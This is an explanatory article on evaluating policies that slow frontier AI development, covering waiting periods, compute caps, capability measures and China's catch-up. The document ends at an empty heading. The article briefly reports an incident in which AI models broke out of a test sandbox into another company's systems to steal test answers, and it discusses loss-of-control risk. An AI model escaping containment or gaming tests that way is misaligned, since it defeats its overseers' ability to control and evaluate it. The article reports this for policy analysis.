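# How to evaluate a policy of slowing frontier AI: risk reduction, competition, prices and access

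## What slowing frontier AI means and what an evaluator must find out

Slowing frontier AI means deliberately reducing the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve, without stopping improvement. Advocates call this pacing. The idea dates to at least 2023, but it became an active political issue in the summer of 2026, when more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to help make a slowdown possible. By December, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, had each published a proposal. Critics argue that a slowdown would protect those companies from competition, keep prices up and let a few firms and officials decide who may use the best models.

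A slowdown need not take existing products away. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez points out that developers could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and people would keep using today's chatbots as before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for less than a halt. He wants companies to keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have.

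### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The same model may write software, answer medical questions and work as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself with software tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build frontier models. A developer whose best model trails theirs is a follower.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs a vast body of text and other data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one in which a model acquires its basic capabilities. Later training turns the model into something people can use. In much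 of it, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Later training also makes the model more capable, so a rule that covered only pretraining would miss some of the gains in capability.

Every stage uses compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Answering customers' questions also takes compute, and a company can move many of its chips between the two uses.

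Open weights and distillation both affect how quickly followers catch up. A developer that releases open weights publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Anthropic's disclosure that Chinese developers had roughly 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose. The article treats distillation as one form of "drafting", a term taken from cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. Followers also copy methods that the leaders have already proven, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. Because followers rely on the leaders in these ways, their pace changes when the leaders' pace does.

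The present alarm comes mostly from developers using their models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, traces the change from early chatbots that supplied short code snippets to agents that write entire files. If models came to do all the work of designing their successors, the result would be full recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic warns might increase the risk of humans losing control. Amodei said in November that today's models cannot do this yet but may be able to in the near future.

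### Four kinds of policy

A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a developer may not use a new model to build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. During the wait, the company may still sell the model, use it for safety research and use older models to develop the next generation. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it dampens the feedback from one generation to the next. The size of this effect depends on how much more the newest model would have sped up research than the previous one, so even a 90-day wait delays very little if the difference is small.

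A compute cap limits the computing power a developer may use to raise capabilities. It does not limit the compute that serves customers or discoveries that get more capability out of the same chips. A cap also reduces capability by less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so capability grows roughly with the logarithm of compute. If, for illustration, each step took ten times the compute of the one before, a developer that lost half its compute would fall short by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a step. Somebody also has to decide which computations count as raising capabilities. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* observes that Amodei concedes companies might game limits on inputs.

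Under a safeguard condition, developers may train or deploy models above a legally set level of capability only with specified safeguards. The law sets no fixed delay. A company with its safeguards ready loses no time, while one that cannot meet the condition may wait indefinitely. The rule could therefore reduce risk without slowing anyone, or amount to an open-ended stop, depending on how hard the safeguards are to build.

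A release hold keeps a finished model from customers for a set time or until it passes tests. The public would notice this policy first, but on its own it does not slow the growth of capability inside a company. The company's researchers can use the model from the day training ends to write code and run experiments for the next one, which still begins on schedule. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. ChinaTalk says a hold "isn't pacing" and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI already often keep their most capable models in-house for months.

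A release hold would also have done little to prevent the incident that set off the 2026 debate. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

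A hold can slow development indirectly. An unreleased model earns nothing, which may eventually shrink the budget for the next one. Followers also have fewer new outputs to learn from, so a hold could slow them more than the company holding back its model. For this reason, ChinaTalk expects American release delays to preserve the real lead over China, and perhaps widen it.

### Where the 2026 proposals came from

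In 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that neither Amodei nor Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 could hardly act in the world and he did not see what useful work researchers would do in the extra months.

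The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it had 1,224 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A rough count he quotes, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories wrote that AI systems might become too capable for anyone to understand or control, that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the United States to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

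Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. He said progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build AI. He also warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable agents could do catastrophic damage if they were as misaligned (as far from what their developers intended) as those in the Hugging Face incident. His plan had three parts. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where such agreements are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support within days.

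In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlines five principles for a federal law. Two of them, risk assessments and embedded evaluators, would mainly produce information. UA.News says the risk assessments would come before each new training run as well as before release. The third, compulsory testing by public agencies or licensed auditors with power to block a dangerous model, amounts to a release hold. The fourth, a speed limit on self-improvement, is a waiting period. For the last, pacing the frontier itself, Amodei offers lawmakers either a compute cap or a safeguard condition. He prefers the safeguard condition, with thresholds that a regulator would set. He also lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily, including a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model.

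In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Gaining one year would take about four generations of models, even if every 90-day wait delayed the next generation by the full 90 days, which is unlikely while older models keep working. Most of that extra time would have to come from the safeguard condition, or from a regulator that used its power to lengthen the wait.

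A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles for standards that developers would share. The first, a safeguard condition, would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each of a series of capability thresholds. The second would limit how smart superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. These limits would rise as safety techniques and human capabilities improve. OpenAI would apply them even to a perfectly aligned system, because it argues that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

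OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text. If the model gave the actual words the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A score of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better. The criteria for passing the first threshold would centre on monitorability, which is roughly whether people can still follow what a model is doing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman leave open where the first limit lies, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that broke it.

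### Who objects, and to what

People oppose a slowdown for different reasons. President Trump cites the race with China, and said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins." Others argue that a slowdown would delay or prevent AI's benefits. The most common complaint is about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to bind it. The New Indian Express traces the theory to the economist George Stigler.

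Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan piece hostile to Anthropic, collects several versions of the charge of capture. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the laboratories to police themselves without a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that rules only rich firms can afford to follow would keep out new competitors. A commenter on X accuses Anthropic of wanting a legal speed limit so that its rivals must wait for it to catch up. The last two complaints are hard to reconcile, because Le Pogam treats Anthropic as a leader shutting out followers, while the commenter treats it as a laggard holding back the leaders. Since they imply different losers under the policy, they are easier to test than the general charge. UA.News also cites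 the economist Alex Tabarrok, who doubts the charge because real capture tends to happen slowly and behind closed doors, while the argument about AI is taking place in public before a wary electorate.

A second group wants a slowdown but does not trust companies to run it. Rodriguez gives the standard argument that while one company holds back, its rivals can win customers, investors and researchers, so nobody wants to go first even if all of them would prefer a slower race. She notes that OpenAI allowed for this pressure in its safety framework in 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Amodei now belongs to this group, since he wants Congress to set binding rules for every frontier developer. OpenAI is harder to place because Altman and Brockman want common standards but give governments no specific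 part in them. Some opponents of new rules would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei would keep liability and add regulation.

Others think the proposals are too weak. In his commentary on Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments and the testing but cannot see what would make either effective. The major laboratories already test their models before release, and a company could game a risk report if it wanted to. He adds that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would still oppose a pause that bound every relevant party, including China. The answer would help separate his worry about rivals from his belief that companies can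 build AI safely. Some people go further and think developers should stop entirely.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take a position between these camps and help to show where they disagree. They read the employees' letter as resting on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. Someone can accept the second claim and still reject the third. Fist and Khan are unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, but they recommend preparing for it now with measures that would do little harm if the danger proved overblown.

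### The questions, and why the tests come first

An evaluator can leave much of this debate aside and ask what a given policy did. The order of the questions matters because later answers depend on earlier ones.

1. Did development slow? The evaluator compares the date at which the frontier reaches a given capability with the baseline, an estimate of when it would have got there without the policy. The difference is the time gained.
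2. Did risk fall? Months gained are worth something only if people use them to make models safer or to prepare for them. Amodei's old question about what anyone would do with the extra time applies to his own plan.
3. Who confirmed it? A company that reports on its own restraint has an interest in the result, and so does a rival that disputes it.
4. What happened to new entrants, prices and access? This covers whether followers could still compete, what buyers paid for the same quality of work, and how long different users waited for a finished model.
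5. Was it worth it? The answer sets the fall in risk against the losses, including benefits that arrived late.

If the answer to the first question is no, an evaluator still has to examine the policy's other effects. A safeguard condition can make models safer without delaying them. A release hold can impose long waits on customers without slowing the growth of capability inside the company, so no time gained offsets the harm to customers.

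An evaluator has to turn all of this into written tests before the policy starts, mainly because the baseline is an estimate. Once the policy is running, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and each side will choose the estimate that favors its case. In a small example of this, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay a proactive safety measure, while the commenter on X called it a missed schedule. Without an independent record of the earlier schedule and the reasons for changing it, an outsider has little basis other than trust for judging between the two accounts.

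The choice of measure creates a similar problem. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. That may be too pessimistic, but the many partial measures may disagree. An evaluator who chooses among them after seeing the results can pick one that shows the slowdown or acceleration they want. Some evidence also disappears if nobody collects it in time. Once products and staff have changed, researchers cannot easily work out what a task cost last year or how long a company had a finished model before releasing it.

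In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first specifying the thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely risky, then pressing a company to move resources to safer work only if it crosses one. They also want any intervention to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising the more cautious developers, or creating a regulator that others could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. They wrote these as criteria for choosing policies, but an evaluator could also check afterwards whether a policy met each one.

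For a 90-day waiting period, an agency could write the test before the law takes effect. It would publish a forecast, with a margin of error, of when the frontier will reach a stated score on a named set of evaluations. It would name the outsiders who will inspect developers' logs to see whether staff used a new model for capability research during the wait, and specify which safety results would count as a fall in risk. It would also record the current cost of a fixed set of tasks and how long outside users wait for a finished model. Finally, it would commit to a definition of failure, for example that the frontier reaches the score within the forecast's margin of error, the safety results have not improved, and outside users are waiting twice as long.

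## Measuring how much development slowed

An evaluator measures a slowdown in time. For a stated level of capability c, the time gained is

G(c) = t₁(c) − t₀(c)

Here t₁ is the date when the best model reached c under the policy, and t₀ is the corresponding date in the baseline. Good tests can establish t₁, but two careful analysts with the same data may estimate t₀ differently.

### Setting the baseline

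Analysts usually estimate t₀ by fitting a trend to developers' progress before the policy and extending it. Their estimates differ mostly because they fit different months.

The most detailed evidence on any one company's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the nonprofit's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low.

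Suppose progress on some capability index sped up from 14 points a year to about 27, and a policy then cut it to 20. Developers now make a year's progress at the old rate in 8.4 months, so the policy looks like a failure against that baseline. But a year's progress at the faster rate now takes them 16 months, so the policy delayed that progress by about four months. The confidence interval for the acceleration matters almost as much as the choice of baseline. The delay was less than a month if progress had really sped up 1.5 times, and nearly a year if it had sped up 2.8 times.

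METR's findings give some reason to prefer the recent rate. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it considers both conclusions tentative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much." An agency would do better to publish two or three baselines in advance, including one in which the pace keeps rising, than to rely on a single baseline.

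The baseline data should also end before developers begin to anticipate the policy. Anthropic postponed a training run in autumn 2026, before Congress had passed any law. A baseline that included those months would count the delay as part of the company's normal pace and understate the effect of a later law.

An evaluator also has to decide which models to count. METR had scores for three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic held back for several months. The internal models made that argument hard to defend. An evaluator should therefore date each model by when its training ended, which requires information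 that only developers have.

### Capability indices and task horizons

Developers retire old tests as models master them, so a single test rarely covers enough years to show a trend. The research institute Epoch AI deals with this by combining many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The underlying model assumes that a system's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability C and the test's difficulty D:

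expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

The number a measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Because different systems take overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can estimate all the values together and place a 2026 model on the same scale as a 2023 model, even if the two never took the same test.

Epoch scores GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, at 158.55. This is a rate of 14.9 points a year, close to Epoch's own estimates of 14 to 15. The rate is 13 if measured from o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.07, with an interval from 153.04 to 157.24, which is as wide as about three and a half months of progress. One model's score is therefore too imprecise to detect a delay of a few weeks, though the scores of several successive models might be enough.

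METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR needed tasks easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so it combined three sets. One had 66 steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, while another had research problems on which experts make progress in eight hours. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it, then has models attempt it. The fitted curve has roughly this form:

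P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

To measure h, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. By May 2026 it had almost run out of them, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An evaluator would miss both a slowdown and an acceleration above such a limit. METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its updated results in November. The paper's full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

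A slowdown is hard to measure partly because some work is easier to check than other work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, the exponential trend continued.

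In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its staff's real research tasks. He finds that the length of task its models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from extrapolations of METR's chart. Four months of data from one company are not conclusive. But if he is right, a baseline drawn from benchmarks exaggerates how quickly useful capability would have grown, and a policy that delays progress on coding tests by six months could delay progress on the work that matters for AI research by a quite different amount.

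### Training compute and perplexity

Compute is easier to define than capability but is a poor substitute for it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI was under pressure from rivals, and extending the later stages of training on a smaller model was quicker than gathering the data and running the experiments needed for a larger one. A measure of progress based on training compute would have shown a decline in the summer of 2025. It would also have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, which METR is confident did not come from faster growth in training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, raised the same problem for lawmakers, who were writing rules on the assumption that better models would come from larger pretraining runs. An inspector can still use compute to check whether a developer obeyed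 a compute cap, but this does not establish whether the cap slowed development.

OpenAI proposed another measure in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asks developers to publish how well their pretrained models predict text that was not in their training data. Using OpenAI's internal codebase as the test text, he reports the logarithm of perplexity, L, which is an average over the text's tokens (words or fragments of words). The scores are so low partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

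GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the scores use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.5. Pachocki says a later model, at about 0.76 or 2.1 choices, began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

The perplexity series misses much of the improvement in OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models improved greatly over that time, mostly through later training and longer reasoning. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro that December, they gained eight points on Epoch's index. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable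 without lowering its perplexity.

He also warns that laboratories use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores can't be compared directly. Scores also depend on how each developer's software divides text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same overall probability to the same file, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 80. If one developer's software divides the file into 100 tokens and the other's into 80, the first developer reports 0.80 per token and the second reports 1.00. That difference is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's models of 2026, but it doesn't show which model is better.

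One remedy is to divide by the length of the file instead:

bits per byte = (N × L) / (B × ln 2)

N is the number of tokens in the file and B is its size in bytes, which is the same for everyone. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested this when he reported a score of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base. His figure can be compared directly with OpenAI's only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and has access to OpenAI's test text. Other developers would need a shared text that none of them had trained on. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers raise a different objection, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

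Even one company's series needs careful interpretation. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that its shape partly reflects how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The scores also have a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where that floor is. As models approach it, the scores will flatten, while each small gain may bring a larger jump in ability.

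An index that includes unreleased models is probably the best of these measures for estimating time gained. Perplexity is a useful supplement for a policy that targets pretraining, and task horizons help explain the result to people who don't have a sense of how much progress an index point represents.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed the start of a training run from November to January, which provides a small case for trying these measures. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei promised to extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by then.

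A six-week delay, or 0.115 years, lowers the index on a given date by 0.115 times its annual gain. Task horizons grow exponentially, so a delay of m months reduces the horizon on a given date by a factor of 2^(m/d), where d is the doubling time in months.

| Baseline | What six weeks is worth |
|---|---|
| Index rising 14 points a year | 1.6 points |
| Index rising 15 points a year | 1.7 points |
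| Index rising 27 points a year (1.9 times a rate of 14) | 3.1 points |
| Horizon doubling every four months | a factor of 1.27 |
| Horizon doubling every seven months, METR's older estimate | a factor of 1.15 |

With a four-month doubling time, a model that would have had a 20-hour horizon on a given day would instead have one of about 16 hours. The index loss of 1.7 points is smaller than the uncertainty around a single model's score. The November run would also have taken time to finish, so finding no change in December would not show whether the policy had slowed development.

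These figures hold only if all six weeks turn into delay, which is unlikely. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research has continued and will offset some of the delay, but by no means all of it. Such research helps developers choose the data and settings for a large training run, so Anthropic may start in January with a better design than it had in November.

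Anthropic will probably also have more chips after the delay. Suppose the training run would have taken 12 weeks in November and the company's computing power doubles every year. After a six-week delay, it has 8% more computing power, and the run takes about 11 weeks. If the extra experiments also let it reach the same capability with 10% less compute, the run takes about 10 weeks. Anthropic has then recovered two of the six weeks without anyone working faster.

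Anthropic could make up more of the delay in the later stages of training, depending partly on where its staff work. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The company may catch up if they return in the spring, but if they stay, later stages may run more slowly and the true delay could exceed six weeks. An evaluator should therefore keep comparing models with the baseline for at least one generation after a delay ends.

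A delay by Anthropic may slow the frontier by less than the length of the delay. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by g weeks and delays by d weeks, the frontier slips by at most the smaller of g and d. With a two-week lead, a six-week delay slows the frontier by two weeks, after which the rival sets it. If Anthropic is not in the lead, its delay does not directly slow the frontier at all. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but that closeness also limits how much one company's delay can slow the frontier.

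Amodei hopes for an indirect effect. His second essay describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices because recruits and customers reward them. If other developers responded by delaying their own training runs, the gain would be larger. An evaluator would need evidence that Anthropic caused those delays, since the developers might have had other reasons.

The starting date is uncertain too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical commentary, points out that no outsider saw the original November schedule and that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month." That looks like the same delay, so an evaluator should count it only once. The commentary still accepts that Anthropic moved something on its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries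 legal risk.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period probably gains much less. Suppose the new model would speed up capability research by a factor s compared with the best model still allowed. During a wait of w days, researchers do what would otherwise have taken them w/s days, so the next model comes later by

w × (1 − 1/s) days

METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year. If four successive models had contributed equally to all of that doubling, s would be about 1.19 for each. A 14-day wait would then delay the next model by about two days, and the 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about 14. At 14 days per generation, it would take about 25 generations to delay development by a year. The delays would be longer if each new model were a bigger improvement on the last. With s equal to 2, they would be 7 and 45 days. They would also be longer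 if new models arrived faster than the waits expired, because researchers would then fall more than one generation behind the newest model.

Some of what a company learns from the exempt safety research will also help it build more capable systems, and Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the period may lengthen. For the rule to work as an experiment, Anthropic would need to record which jobs used the new model and what they produced.

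### Developers outside the policy

If a US law slowed American AI development, it would not bind Chinese companies. ChinaTalk argues that they would still be less likely than many people assume to carry on at the same speed, catch up and take the lead. Its analysis uses estimates from Epoch and the Institute for Progress to work out how designs for a slowdown would affect Chinese AI. The designs come from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought.

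1. Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, judged by public release.
2. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. From the historical relation between compute and capability, the Institute for Progress calculates that this alone should give a lead of about 13 months.
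3. The same institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. Evidence is scarce, and it relied partly on experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which used outputs of its R1 model to train smaller ones.
4. Thirteen minus 6.5 is 6.5, which is close to the gap Epoch observes.

If that is right, learning from American models lets Chinese developers close about half the lead that American compute should provide. When a leader finishes a model three months late, its followers wait three more months to copy it, so they also slow down, though probably by less than the leader.

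We can roughly estimate how long Chinese developers would take to catch up by measuring capability in months of American progress at the normal pace. If American developers slowed to half speed, and Chinese developers kept their present speed and all the help they get from following, they would close a seven-month gap in 14 months. If they instead had to rely entirely on their own resources, they would start 13 months behind and need 26 months. The actual time would fall in between, because a follower gains less from copying as the gap narrows. If American developers stopped entirely, catching up would take 7 to 13 months. A single six-week delay, even by every American company, would leave the gap at more than five and a half months.

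The same figures give a rough estimate of how much a compute cap would shorten the American lead. An advantage of 16 times is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 3.25 months. American developers who gave up half the compute they use to raise capabilities would lose about 3.25 months of their lead. They would have to give up three quarters to lose all 6.5 months. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion without this arithmetic, saying that limits on inputs would remove a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it.

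ChinaTalk's own corrections weaken the agreement between the 13-month and seven-month figures. It believes the true American lead is about nine months, two months longer than release dates suggest, because American developers hold finished models back while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. If compute explains a 13-month lead, copying then recovers only four months. Yet ChinaTalk also suspects that copying is worth more than 6.5 months, since distillation is only one form of it. Both corrections can be true only if the lead without copying would be nearly 16 months, which is more than compute alone would explain. An evaluator should probably treat the value of copying as somewhere from four months to seven or more.

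Chinese developers may be gaining less from distilling American models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who collect outputs to train their own models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says testers who try to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If these defences last, Chinese developers will fall further behind but will also depend less on what Americans do next, so an American slowdown will slow them less.

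ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will be enough. Resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell the conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Chinese companies have concentrated on coding, where a customer can see the files a model edits and the tests it runs even when its reasoning is hidden. An Alibaba campaign that Anthropic disclosed in September involved 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and long tasks. ChinaTalk also thinks Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding, so an average gap of seven months may overstate the American lead in the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

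ChinaTalk is unconvinced by the further objection that Chinese developers might make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms. It cites Epoch's Anson Ho, who argues that developers with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect those with less to find such improvements faster. Chinese discoveries also help American companies. America's compute advantage may be less stable. Smuggling and foreign cloud services help China, while tighter export controls would hurt it, and either effect could matter more than a slowdown of a few weeks.

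The argument that China would overtake is stronger against a long slowdown than a short one. On the figures above, half speed for more than about two years would give up the lead even if copying were worth nothing by the end. Amodei, who opposes a full pause partly for this reason, puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks it is larger, especially if measured by whether China could push the frontier forward by itself. That ability matters because a Chinese company that caught up would have no one left to copy. Catching up would still end the delay, since the capability the policy was meant to delay would then exist in a country it does not cover.

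Fear of losing the race may also lead governments to end a slowdown early. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao compares the situation to the Manhattan Project and warns that governments afraid of falling behind may tolerate catastrophic risks. A slowdown that officials abandon as soon as a strong Chinese model appears would slow development by less than any of these estimates.

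An evaluator should therefore run the calculation twice, once for developers the policy covers and once for the best model anywhere. The second calculation should include American companies that did not sign a voluntary agreement and smaller rivals below a law's threshold. If covered developers reach a capability five months after the date expected without the policy, but an uncovered developer reaches it two months after that date, the policy has delayed the capability by only two months.

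### False readings

Fewer releases do not show that capabilities are growing more slowly. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, so dating it by its general release would record a four-month delay that did not occur inside the company. Conversely, if a developer releases several stored models at once, progress looks faster than it was. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids these errors because its first option, a temporary pause on improving models, explicitly includes internal ones.

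A disappointing product can also make it look as if development has slowed when it hasn't. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, several publications asked whether progress was ending. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objected that they were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. On one composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. Developers were releasing models more often, so each step looked smaller. If a slowdown policy had begun that summer, its supporters could have credited it with the apparent stall.

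Reporters drew a similar conclusion from compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says GPT-5's smaller pretraining run seemed to confirm that "scaling is dead." Many people in the industry disagreed because they thought companies were waiting for new data centres, and Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to need more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Before attributing a drop in training compute to a policy, an evaluator should check whether developers were waiting for chips or had moved their effort to another stage.

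Scores may also flatten because the test no longer has enough hard questions. Evaluators can check whether the best models still fail a substantial share of the tasks. They can also give the same models a harder test that earlier models took. If the scores spread out again, the old test had reached its ceiling.

A policy can make a measure unreliable. If regulators set limits in terms of perplexity, developers would have good reason to improve models in ways that leave perplexity unchanged, such as longer reasoning and more training after pretraining. Perplexity was nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which suggests how much capability developers could add this way. An evaluator can guard against this by keeping some tests secret and never using the score that triggers a limit as the only evidence that the limit worked.

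## Estimating how much the delay reduced risk

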